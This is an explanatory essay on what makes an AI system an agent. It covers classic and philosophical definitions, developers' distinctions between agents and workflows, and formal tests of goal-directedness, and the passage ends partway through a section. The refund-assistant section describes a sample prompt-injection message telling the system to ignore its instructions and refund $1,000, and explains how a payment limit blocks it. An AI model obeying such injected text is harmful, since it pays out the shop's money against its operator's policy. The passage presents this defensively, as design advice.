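# What Makes an AI System an Agent: Definitions, Degrees and Taxonomies

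## What is an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent in the broadest sense is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers in the 1990s applied the word to robots and to software that filtered e-mail. Since the end of 2024, companies have sold "AI agents" in a narrower sense, meaning products built on a language model that carry out tasks for the user as well as answering questions. Philosophers mostly reserve the word for beings that act intentionally, and lawyers for people who act on someone else's behalf. These senses overlap, so two people can discuss agents for some time before noticing that they mean different things.

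Commercial products called agents vary a good deal. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used ones as they stood on 31 December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code runs in a terminal (the text window in which programmers type commands) and can do general tasks by writing and running code. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that can operate web pages itself. Microsoft Copilot Studio belongs to a group of business platforms that typically work as flow charts, in which a person lays out the steps and a language model does some of the work within them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found vendors using "agent" even for systems that take one prompt, give one response and stop.

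Staufer and colleagues call the existing definitions "nebulous" and decline to choose among them. The question was already awkward in 1995, when *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings) reported computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for people who build agents as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the field could manage without an agreed definition as long as people kept building useful things, but they worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

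### The parts of an AI agent

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that continues whatever text it is given. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot, for example, open a file.

Developers turn a model's text into action by including in its input a list of tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and a format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, known as a tool call, ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This software, known as the scaffold, also keeps a record of what has happened so far.

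Suppose a programmer types "the invoice tests are failing, fix them". The scaffold passes this message and the list of tools to the model, which first outputs a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and returns an error message that identifies a line in a file. In its next three outputs, the model requests the file, an edit to that line, and another test run. If the tests pass, the model responds in ordinary text with no tool call, which the scaffold treats as the signal to stop. The files and tests are the system's environment, meaning everything outside it that it can sense or change. The edited file is also external state, because the edit remains after the program closes.

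An AI agent, in the working sense of the term, is a system built on a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through tools. The model's output determines the control flow, which is the rule that decides which step runs next. In sample code from Mitchell and colleagues, a tool call is a single line that runs whichever function the model picked, while a multi-step agent is a loop, and the model controls whether it repeats. "Agentic system" is a looser term that also covers workflows, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps in code.

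Staufer and colleagues use "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computational processes and do not attribute human-like intention to the systems.

The loop is much older than language models. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, trace one version of it to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and it learns to maximize the total reward. The system in the invoice example gets back only more text, with no numerical reward, and its goal depends on the programmer's sentence and how the model's training leads it to interpret that sentence.

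### The classic definitions

The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which 200 colleges and universities used the year it came out. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through effectors, parts such as wheels or arms.

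Inside this very wide class they sorted agents by what happens between the sensing and the acting. An automated taxi shows the differences:

- A simple reflex agent applies rules to its current input alone. If the car in front brakes, it brakes.
- A reflex agent with an internal model also keeps track of what it cannot see at the moment, such as the motorcycle that has just passed into its blind spot.
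- A goal-based agent works out where its possible actions would lead. Which way to turn at a junction depends on where the passenger wants to go, and no rule about the junction alone can settle it.
- A utility-based agent can also compare several ways of reaching the goal, trading speed against safety or cost.

The textbook also describes learning agents, which improve with experience. A designer can add learning to any of the four types. Mitchell and colleagues still refer readers to this scheme as a classic one with consensus behind it.

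The problem with the definition itself is that it rules out very little. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, and if taking input counts as sensing and giving output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig offered the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and said that they did not mean it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. That is reasonable for a textbook, but less useful to someone who has to decide whether a given product is an agent.

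Wooldridge and Jennings separated a weak notion of agency from a strong one. A system has weak agency if it has autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Autonomy means that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. Social ability means that it exchanges messages with other agents or people in some kind of language. Reactivity means that it responds in good time to changes in its environment, and pro-activeness means that it also takes the initiative towards a goal.

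Their example of such an agent was a "softbot", or software robot, that operated in a computer's file system. Its sensors were commands that returned information, such as one that lists the files in a folder, and its effectors were commands that changed something, such as one that moves a file. Thirty years later, Claude Code uses the same kind of commands, although a language model produces them.

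Researchers who used "agent" in the strong sense meant a system that has the four properties and that its designers also describe or build in terms of knowledge, beliefs, desires, intentions or obligations. Wooldridge and Jennings suggested that such a description needs at least one attitude that carries information about the world, such as a belief, and at least one that guides action, such as a desire or an intention. They also listed optional attributes, including benevolence, the assumption that an agent will always try to do what someone asks of it.

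Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would cover everything with the essence of agency but exclude ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda. Its actions must also affect what it senses later. An agenda counts as the agent's own even if evolution supplied it, as with animals, or a designer built it in.

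Their test case is a payroll program, which does not qualify as an agent even though one could say that it senses hours and rates of pay and acts by producing payslips. Its output does not normally affect what it senses later, since this month's payslips do not change next month's hours. It also does not act over time, because it runs once and then, as they put it, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document is not an agent for the same reasons, but one that watches the typing and corrects on the fly might be. Both spell checkers do the same task, so the task does not determine whether a program is an agent.

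On this account, whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment. For example, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room.

The requirement that outputs affect later inputs is still the most useful part of the definition, because it distinguishes systems that work in a loop from those that don't. The one-prompt, one-response systems that vendors sell as agents resemble the payroll program, whose output doesn't affect its later input. In the invoice example, the edit changes the result of the next test run. Chatbots fall awkwardly between the two, because a chatbot's reply affects what the user types next, but the user is the only thing it acts on.

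Franklin and Graesser conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful. They expected researchers to divide it into subclasses by adding properties such as learning, mobility or planning.

### Beliefs and intentions, or successful prediction

All these definitions, except strong agency, describe what an agent does. Philosophers have mostly asked what must underlie a movement for it to count as an action. Someone who accidentally knocks a glass off the table with an elbow and someone who throws it on the floor both move an arm, but only the thrower performs an action.

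What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the late 1950s and early 1960s. On this view, an event is somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one description. If you turn on the light intentionally and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is also your action, because it is the same event as turning on the light.

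Davidson's work also provided the basis for the standard theory, which explains intention in terms of causes. Roughly, a movement is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. In the simplest case, these states are a desire for some outcome and a belief that the movement will bring it about. On this theory, an agent is a being organised so that its beliefs, desires and intentions can cause the appropriate movements.

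An example from Davidson (1973) shows why the words "in the right way" are needed. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most serious problem that the standard theory has faced.

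The theory sets a high bar for machines. Most of its defenders are realists about mental states. They hold that a system has a belief only if it has an internal state that is about something and has the right content, and they expect the system to be able to use that content as a premise in reasoning. Davidson went further, holding that only creatures with language have attitudes such as belief. This requirement excludes animals but less clearly excludes language models, although fluent output does not show that a model has beliefs.

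Writers on AI agents disagree about whether agency requires mental states. Mitchell and colleagues regard the "agency" of artificial agents as questionable because these systems are not known to have mental states of the kind philosophers have discussed, and they prefer to speak of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drop the requirement, saying that a robot may cross a room and carry out complex tasks in it without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia also allows for this view, since one can read the standard theory as an account of intentional agency only and accept that simpler kinds exist.

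In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium.

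We use the intentional stance when even a thing's design is inaccessible. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. For example, a player might predict that a chess computer will not take a knight because it knows that it would lose a rook in the exchange. Very few players could say what is happening in the computer's circuits, but they do not need to know this to make the prediction.

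In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett argues that any system, "whatever its innards", is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. On his view, nobody needs to look inside the system and find the beliefs.

One difficulty is that the strategy works on nearly everything. Dennett himself applied it to clams, to apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician had described to him as wanting the best way to ground. Wooldridge and Jennings quote an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is consistent but gains us nothing, because we already have a simpler, mechanical one. From this they drew the stricter condition that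 an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. This excludes the light switch, but it also makes agency depend partly on what other explanations the observer has, since, as they admit, the more we know about a system, the less we need intentional explanations.

In *The intentional stance*, Dennett considered an extreme version of this worry. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and never thought of us as having beliefs, and he asked whether our having beliefs depends on who is observing us. He answered that the Martians would be missing objective patterns in human behaviour, which support real predictions but are visible only from the intentional stance.

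This seems right, since whether a prediction comes true is not up to the person who makes it. But it leaves open how far the pattern extends beyond the cases already examined. A contributor to the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency but denies that arguments about AI risk can rest on it. The contributor says those arguments need other support, such as details of the mechanism or measured trends.

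### The thermostat

The thermostat entered this debate largely through John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on, no beliefs about its own beliefs, and no grasp of the concept "too cold", which belongs to our language and not the thermostat's.

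McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that the benefit was modest for a single thermostat and that he was partly being provocative. But he saw some benefit for thermostats in general, because the same three beliefs can be ascribed to different models even though they measure temperature in different ways.

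His story about his own house shows the usefulness better. The upstairs was too hot, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. It turned out that a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve had stuck. Words like "believed", "tried" and "couldn't" sorted the possible faults into kinds before anyone had inspected the pipes.

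The philosopher John Searle found the idea ridiculous. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he put it at the top of his list of exaggerated claims for the computer and said that McCarthy, when asked, had recited the three beliefs to him. The story is not a strong objection, because McCarthy had already conceded most of what makes it funny. McCarthy also ascribed mental qualities one at a time and refused to treat them together as a mind. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he held that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, so we should not expect them to hold up in every hard case a philosopher can construct.

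McCarthy's thermostat is a quick way to tell the definitions apart, although he was writing about belief, not defining "agent". In the table, Franklin and Graesser's verdict is one they state themselves, and Dennett includes the thermostat among the artifacts on which his strategy works. The other verdicts follow from the conditions each definition sets.

| Definition | Is a thermostat an agent? | What decides it |
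|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes | It has a sensor and a switch, which makes it a simple reflex agent |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak agency | Probably not | It reacts but never takes the initiative |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | The heat it turns on changes the temperature it senses next |
| Standard theory, on the realist reading | No | It has no state that it could use as a premise in reasoning |
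| Dennett | Yes, modestly | Treating it as a believer predicts when the boiler will go off |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, simplest description | No | The mechanical description is simpler |

Complexity does not explain the pattern. Franklin and Graesser count a thermostat as an agent but not a payroll program, which is far more complicated. McCarthy similarly remarked that cars are more complex than thermostats but much harder to credit with beliefs.

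The definitions also disagree about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps the person repairing it. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, it is no longer an agent, because it no longer acts on the room. Similarly, whatever one thinks a language model knows, disconnecting it from its scaffold and tools removes most of what it can do.

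### Degrees of agency

A yes-or-no definition of an agent is therefore either too broad or too narrow. A loose definition includes thermostats, while one that requires real beliefs may exclude every machine on the market. Neither distinguishes Claude Code from a fixed workflow that uses a language model for one step.

Many recent writers treat agency as a matter of degree. Mitchell and colleagues place systems on a scale according to how much control people hand over to the software, and they blame some of the public confusion about agents on writing that makes no such distinctions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They argue that regulators who treat very different systems alike will restrict some needlessly and leave dangerous gaps in the rules for others.

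I think it is fair to call this progress, but it settles less than it seems to.

Treating agency as a matter of degree requires specifying which properties are being measured. On autonomy alone, a thermostat that runs all winter without anyone directing or approving its steps would rank above a coding assistant that asks permission before each edit. Adding goal complexity and generality corrects this, since the thermostat scores next to nothing on either. But several dimensions don't produce a single order from less to more agentic, so someone has to decide how to weigh a narrow system's autonomy against a closely supervised system's generality.

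The bottom of the scale is also unsettled. One can say that a thermostat has very little agency or none, and the choice doesn't affect how anyone would grade Comet or Copilot Studio. It does matter to defenders of the standard theory, who ask whether a system has beliefs and intentions at all, which a high autonomy score doesn't help to establish.

People who make lists or write rules also need a cut-off, which a scale does not provide. Staufer and colleagues declined to define "agent" but still had to decide which products to include. One of their conditions was that a product could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. Three is workable, but another team could have chosen two or ten without contradicting any of the definitions above.

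## When does a language-model system count as an agent rather than a workflow?

Staufer and colleagues set their cut-off by counting tool calls. Developers more often look at whether the code or the model decides the order of the calls. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang call an agentic system a workflow if it follows "predefined code paths" and an agent if the model directs the process.

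A developer can read a workflow's code and list the possible routes through it before it runs, but an agent's route doesn't exist until the model produces it.

Workflows and agents are both built from what Anthropic calls an augmented LLM, a large language model with additions such as search, tools and memory. A system can therefore have tools without being an agent.

### The five workflow patterns

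Anthropic describes five common patterns for workflows, which leave different amounts of the control flow to a model:

- In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the call before it. One call might write an outline and the next the full document. The developer decides every step, although ordinary code can check the outline and halt the process if it fails.
- In routing, a model or an older kind of classifier sorts the input, and the code sends it down the matching branch. The model picks the branch, but only from a list that the developer wrote.
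- In parallelization, the code starts several calls at once and combines their outputs. For example, several calls might look for security holes in the same program and then vote. The developer decides which calls run.
- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model splits a task into subtasks, hands them to other model calls and merges the results. The model decides what the subtasks are. This suits a change to a large program, where nobody knows in advance how many files need editing.
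- In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one call writes a draft and another criticises it, in a loop. The developer fixes the two roles, and the evaluator's verdict determines whether there is another round.

Only chaining and parallelization fit the definition of a workflow neatly. In the other three patterns, a model's output affects which step runs next or how many steps there are. Anthropic still counts them as workflows because the developer set the limits within which the model chooses, so the line between workflow and agent depends partly on how narrow those limits are.

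### A refund assistant built four ways

Suppose an online shop wants software to handle messages about refunds. Version A is a chatbot that only answers questions, with the refund policy in its input. Version B can also look up an order. When a customer asks about an order, the model outputs a single lookup request, the scaffold runs it, and the model writes an answer from the result.

Version C pays refunds through a fixed pipeline. The customer types an order number into a form and adds a message. A model labels the message, and ordinary code does the rest:

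```
label = model("Is this a refund request?", message)
if label is "no":
    pass_to_staff(message)
else:
    order = look_up(order_number)
    if order arrived within the last 30 days and order.price <= 100:
        pay(order.price)
        send("Your refund is on its way.")
    else:
        send("This order does not qualify.")
```

Version D is instructed to resolve the complaint within the shop's policy. It has five tools, which let it look up an order, track a parcel, read the customer's account, search the policy and pay a refund.

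```
history = [instruction, message]
repeat up to 20 times:
    output = model(history, tools)
    if output contains no tool call:
        send(output)
        stop
    result = run(output.tool_call)
    add output and result to history
pass_to_staff(history)
```

An awkward complaint might come from a customer who bought a kettle for $40 and four mugs for $24. Two of the mugs arrived broken. She reported this on the third day, and the shop sent new mugs to her old address. Five weeks after the first delivery, she writes that she no longer wants any mugs, just a refund for the two that broke.

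In version C, the model only labels the message, and it correctly labels this one a refund request. The code looks up the order, finds that it arrived 35 days ago, and refuses the refund. If she had written a week earlier, the code would have paid her $64, including the price of a kettle that works. Both results are wrong, even though the label is correct.

A good run of version D would go like this:

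1. The model requests the order. The result includes the prices, the delivery date and a note of the breakage she reported on day three.
2. It requests tracking for the replacement, which went to the old address.
3. It requests her account, which shows that she had updated her address before the shop sent the parcel.
4. It searches the policy and finds that a breakage qualifies if the customer reports it within 30 days.
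5. It requests a refund of $12, and the scaffold pays it.
6. It writes to the customer. This output contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. The model had no reason to check her address until the tracking result came back.

In a worse run, the model might refund all four mugs because the shop sells them as a set, or overlook the note about the breakage and refuse a refund. Customers may also try to manipulate it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a sample attack that tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. In version C, this attack cannot produce a refund larger than the price of the order, because the code sets the amount. In version D, the model sets the amount, so the attack could succeed unless the developer builds a limit into the payment tool. OpenAI recommends rating each tool by features such as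 reversibility and financial impact, and using the ratings to trigger checks before risky calls.

The developer of version C could add branches for partial refunds and misdirected parcels, but the next unusual complaint would need another branch. *What are agents?*, from the documentation for Hugging Face's agent-building library, gives a similar example. A surfing company's customer can come on Monday but has forgotten their passport and may be delayed until Wednesday. They ask to surf on Tuesday morning, with cancellation insurance. A fixed workflow is unlikely to have a branch for this request. Hugging Face still advises developers to code every step themselves if a fixed workflow fits all the requests.

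### Where other developers draw the line

OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It also requires that the language model control how the workflow runs, which excludes simple chatbots and classifiers. OpenAI calls any sequence of steps towards the user's goal a workflow, so its agents carry out workflows, whereas Anthropic treats workflows as the alternative to agents.

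Version C shows why the stricter condition is needed. It pays refunds without anyone stepping in, so it arguably accomplishes tasks independently, but its code controls the steps. OpenAI often leaves the condition out. Willison (2025) quoted a definition from the press pack for the company's October 2025 developer event that describes an agent only as a system that can work independently on behalf of the user. OpenAI's *Agents*, a page for developers, gives the same definition as the guide and adds that agents use a model to make decisions and have access to tools.

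Hugging Face draws no sharp line between agents and workflows. It defines agents as programs in which the model's outputs control the workflow, and rates that control from zero to three stars. A program gets zero stars if the model's output doesn't affect which step runs next, one if the output determines which branch of an if/else statement runs, and two if it selects a function to run. A program gets three stars if one agent can start another or the model can write its own tools.

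After collecting 211 definitions, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) settled on a shorter definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal determines when the loop stops, and a person or another model can set it. Willison doesn't require a separate memory, because the record of earlier steps serves as one.

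The table applies each developer's criteria to the refund assistant.

| Version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answers questions | Single model call | Not an agent | No stars | Not an agent |
| B, looks up an order | Augmented LLM | Unclear | Two stars | Not an agent |
| C, fixed pipeline | Workflow | Not an agent, on the stricter condition | One star | Not an agent |
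| D, resolves the complaint | Agent | Agent | Two stars | Agent |

They all count version D as an agent, and version B is the hardest to classify. The model in version B hardly controls a workflow, yet the first code sample in OpenAI's guide is a "weather agent" with a single tool. Willison writes in *Building effective agents*, his note on Anthropic's article, that calling an augmented LLM an agent "never felt right" to him.

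Hugging Face's stars give two odd results. Version B ranks above version C, although C can pay out money and B can only read, because the stars measure control over the program's flow rather than what a system can do to the world. Versions B and D also get the same score. Hugging Face originally gave three stars to a model that controls the loop, according to the table copied in *Agents, agents, better agents…*, but its current documentation gives two. Now only the category names distinguish a single tool call from a multi-step agent.

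Willison's formula has continued to fit version D and similar systems well, and he still used it in 2026. It is a poorer fit for the "always-on agents" that Anthropic described in November 2026, which run indefinitely and decide when to act. Each burst of activity may be a loop that ends, but the whole system has no obvious stopping point.

### Mixed designs

Anthropic has broadened its use of "workflow" to include systems that contain agents. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line in which the developer fixes the order of the stations and an agent works at each one. Anthropic's advice on where to start has also changed. In 2024, it told developers to begin with simple prompts and add multi-step systems only when those fell short. In 2026, it tells them to try a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and to build a workflow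 only if the agent can't do the task reliably.

The refund assistant could also use an agent for just one step. The code would label the message and pass refund requests to an agent with version D's four read-only tools. The agent would investigate and propose an amount. Before paying, the code would check that the amount did not exceed the price of the items and that the customer had reported the fault in time. The customer with the broken mugs would get her $12. Nobody could get $1,000 by sending a persuasive message, although someone might still get a refund for a working kettle that way.

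This system is a workflow with an agent inside it, and calling the whole system by either name hides a difference in how the parts are tested. A tester can check the coded routes one by one but has to run the agent many times to learn how it tends to behave. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at the software company Salesforce, offer customers six levels of control over its agents, from letting the agent choose its actions freely at level 1 to a deterministic script at level 6. Their levels rise as the developer gains control, whereas Hugging Face's stars increase as the model gains control.

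An orchestrator is harder to classify. Given the complaint about the mugs, it might create one subtask for the breakage and another for the parcel, neither of which the developer had listed. Anthropic calls this pattern a workflow. OpenAI's guide describes a similar design, in which a central "manager" uses specialised agents as tools, but it calls the manager an agent.

A useful test is whether the central model receives any results before it decides the next step. An orchestrator that splits the task once and merges the results cannot follow up when one of them shows that the parcel went to the old address. If it can create new subtasks after the first results come back, it runs the same kind of loop as version D, with other models in place of the lookup tools.

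An agent can also write its own workflow. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model writes a script for the user's task, and separate software runs the script, which starts many further agents, or subagents. Anthropic describes the difference from ordinary subagents as "who holds the plan". The model ordinarily decides turn by turn what to start next, but in a dynamic workflow the script contains the loop, the branches and the intermediate results, and only the final answer goes back to the model. Claude Code also prevents the script from using the current time or random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls.

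While the script runs, its steps follow an existing code path, as in any workflow. But the model wrote that path for this one task, so it directed its own process over the task as a whole. The term "predefined" is ambiguous about who must write the path and how far in advance. In some settings, Claude Code shows the user the planned phases and lets them read the script before approving it. The user can also save the script and run it again later. Its outer layer is then an ordinary workflow, written by a model.

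### Predictability, delay and cost

Anthropic recommends workflows for predictability and consistency on well-defined tasks. Agents are more flexible, but they cost more and their errors can compound.

In the example of the complaint about the mugs, version C has three possible routes, so a tester can try all of them. Version D has five tools and a limit of twenty steps, which allows 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, different sequences of twenty tool calls, before counting the different inputs the model could give each tool. Almost none of these sequences would occur, but a tester can't list in advance the ones that will.

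Version C makes one model call. Version D makes six, one after another because each depends on the last result, and its input grows at every step. Providers usually charge by the token, a short fragment of text. If the first input has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the six calls take in 19,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 for a single call with the same first input. Caching repeated text reduces the difference, but version C can also use a cheaper model, since OpenAI suggests that a small one may be enough for classification while a refund decision may need a more capable one. The shop has to weigh these savings against the cost of wrongly refused customers who write again.

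Workflows can be expensive too. Parallel calls save time but cost more, and evaluator-optimizer loops multiply the number of tokens used. Anthropic describes these trade-offs but doesn't quantify them.

The figures that companies publish mostly don't compare agents with workflows. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a white paper for business customers, reports that Intercom's customer service agent resolved 51% of queries on average before customisation and cut response times from 30 minutes to seconds, but it gives no figure for a fixed pipeline on the same queries. It also cites internal research in which systems of several agents outperformed single agents by 90.2% on complex tasks that required pursuing several independent directions at once. This compares kinds of agent, and it doesn't show that adding agents helps in general. In October 2026, Anthropic advised that using fewer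 subagents can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

In the largest example, from Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Jarred Sumner used dynamic workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The work produced about 750,000 lines of code and took eleven days from first commit to merge. The new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests but was not yet in production. Anthropic warns that dynamic workflows can use substantially more tokens than a typical session, but it doesn't report how many the Bun translation used or how a single agent would have done on the same task.

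## Can agency be tested for or measured?

The refund assistant was easy to classify because its code was available. A customer who only exchanges messages with it can't see the code, and even its developer can't read a language model's goals from the numbers that make it up. Since 2018, several research groups, most with members at Google's AI lab DeepMind, have proposed ways to find out whether a system is an agent or how far it pursues a goal.

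Most proposals start from Dennett's intentional stance. That stance works on nearly everything, so a formal test needs something to compare it with.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare it with a mechanical explanation. They describe a "device" by its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. An observer who begins undecided watches the system act and applies Bayes' rule:

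```
P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)
```

A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, and D is their probability if it is a device. The observer doesn't know which goal the agent would have or which rule the device would follow, so A is a weighted average over a list of possible goals, and D over a list of possible rules. The calculation of A allows for agents that make mistakes.

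Suppose a dot on a grid makes ten moves, all to the right, towards a target. A goal-seeker that sometimes errs would make each move with probability 0.7, and a device that moves at random in four directions would do so with probability 0.25. The probability of all ten moves is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, for the goal-seeker (A) and 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, for the device (D). The odds that the dot is an agent are 2.8¹⁰, or about 30,000 to 1.

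But random movement is a weak alternative to test against. A device that moves right with probability 0.9 at each step gives D = 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the same ten moves now give odds of 12 to 1 that the dot is a device. The odds also depend on the weights. If the observer's list contains many devices and the right-moving one has less than about 8% of the total weight, the odds favour the agent again.

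More evidence can help. If the experimenter moves the target to the left and the dot follows it, the odds change from 12 to 1 against the agent to 1.7 to 1 in its favour. This is because the dot's move has a probability of 0.7 under the agent model, but only about 0.03 under the right-moving device model (assuming that the device's remaining 0.1 is split equally among the other three directions).

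Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving among walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's possible goals were the four balloons, while a device could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the likelihoods favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 900 to 1. A clumsy trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of the 36 needed, was still classified as an agent's because the balloon was so hard to reach.

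In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the agent model assumed a fixed goal, it explained this worse than the device model did. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent model explained it much better than the device model. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent, as well as which kinds of device, the observer considers.

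A more general version would weight each description by its length, with every extra bit halving the weight. This explains why even a purely reactive system can count as an agent. Describing the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes a move directly from the board position mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, but the goal-based description "it wants to win at Go" is short. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally short.

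Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), note that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

### Changing what the actions do

A system can also produce a useful result by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. They argue that a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake the rock for an agent that wants to stop the water. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently.

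The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time.

The experimenter now changes the world and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change:

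| Change | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | Right |
| The cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| The mouse lands on its chosen side only 25% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| The choice has no effect on where it lands | Same | Same | Neither |

A mouse that wants the cheese changes its policy after either of the middle two changes. The experimenter records this as arrows in a causal graph:

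```
Within one trial:    choice --> position --> cheese

Across trials:       slipperiness of the ice ---> policy
                     usual place of the cheese -> policy
```

The upper line shows ordinary cause and effect. The lower arrows show that the policy depends on what happens after the choice. These arrows alone don't prove that the mouse is an agent, because its policy might respond to the cheese's location for some other reason.

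The experimenter therefore cuts the link between choice and position, as in the last row of the table. If the mouse no longer adapts when the cheese moves, it was adapting because of what its choice could achieve, and the choice counts as a decision. Next, the experimenter restores that link and cuts the one between position and cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese, and the cheese counts as its goal.

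A thermostat is not an agent by this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't. By contrast, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo look for an interpretation of a machine's internal state as beliefs about a decision problem, and they ignore how the machine was made.

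The difference matters for language models, whose weights usually stay fixed after training. Suppose the shop changes the payment tool in version D of the refund assistant to take cents instead of dollars, and updates the tool's description. For a $12 refund, the model now requests 1,200 instead of 12. One could say that the system adapted to a change in what its actions do, or that a fixed rule received different text and gave a different output. The definition supports the first reading only if "policy" means the way the assistant handles refunds under one set of instructions, rather than the whole rule that maps input text to output text.

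Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond to changes in the best possible way and that no two agents have exactly the same goal. When a person and a robot have the same goal, the procedure wrongly classifies them as a single agent.

### A score in bits

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace it with a score. They also object that the earlier test finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller has represented the policy and the rules of the environment as separate variables, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same in either model.

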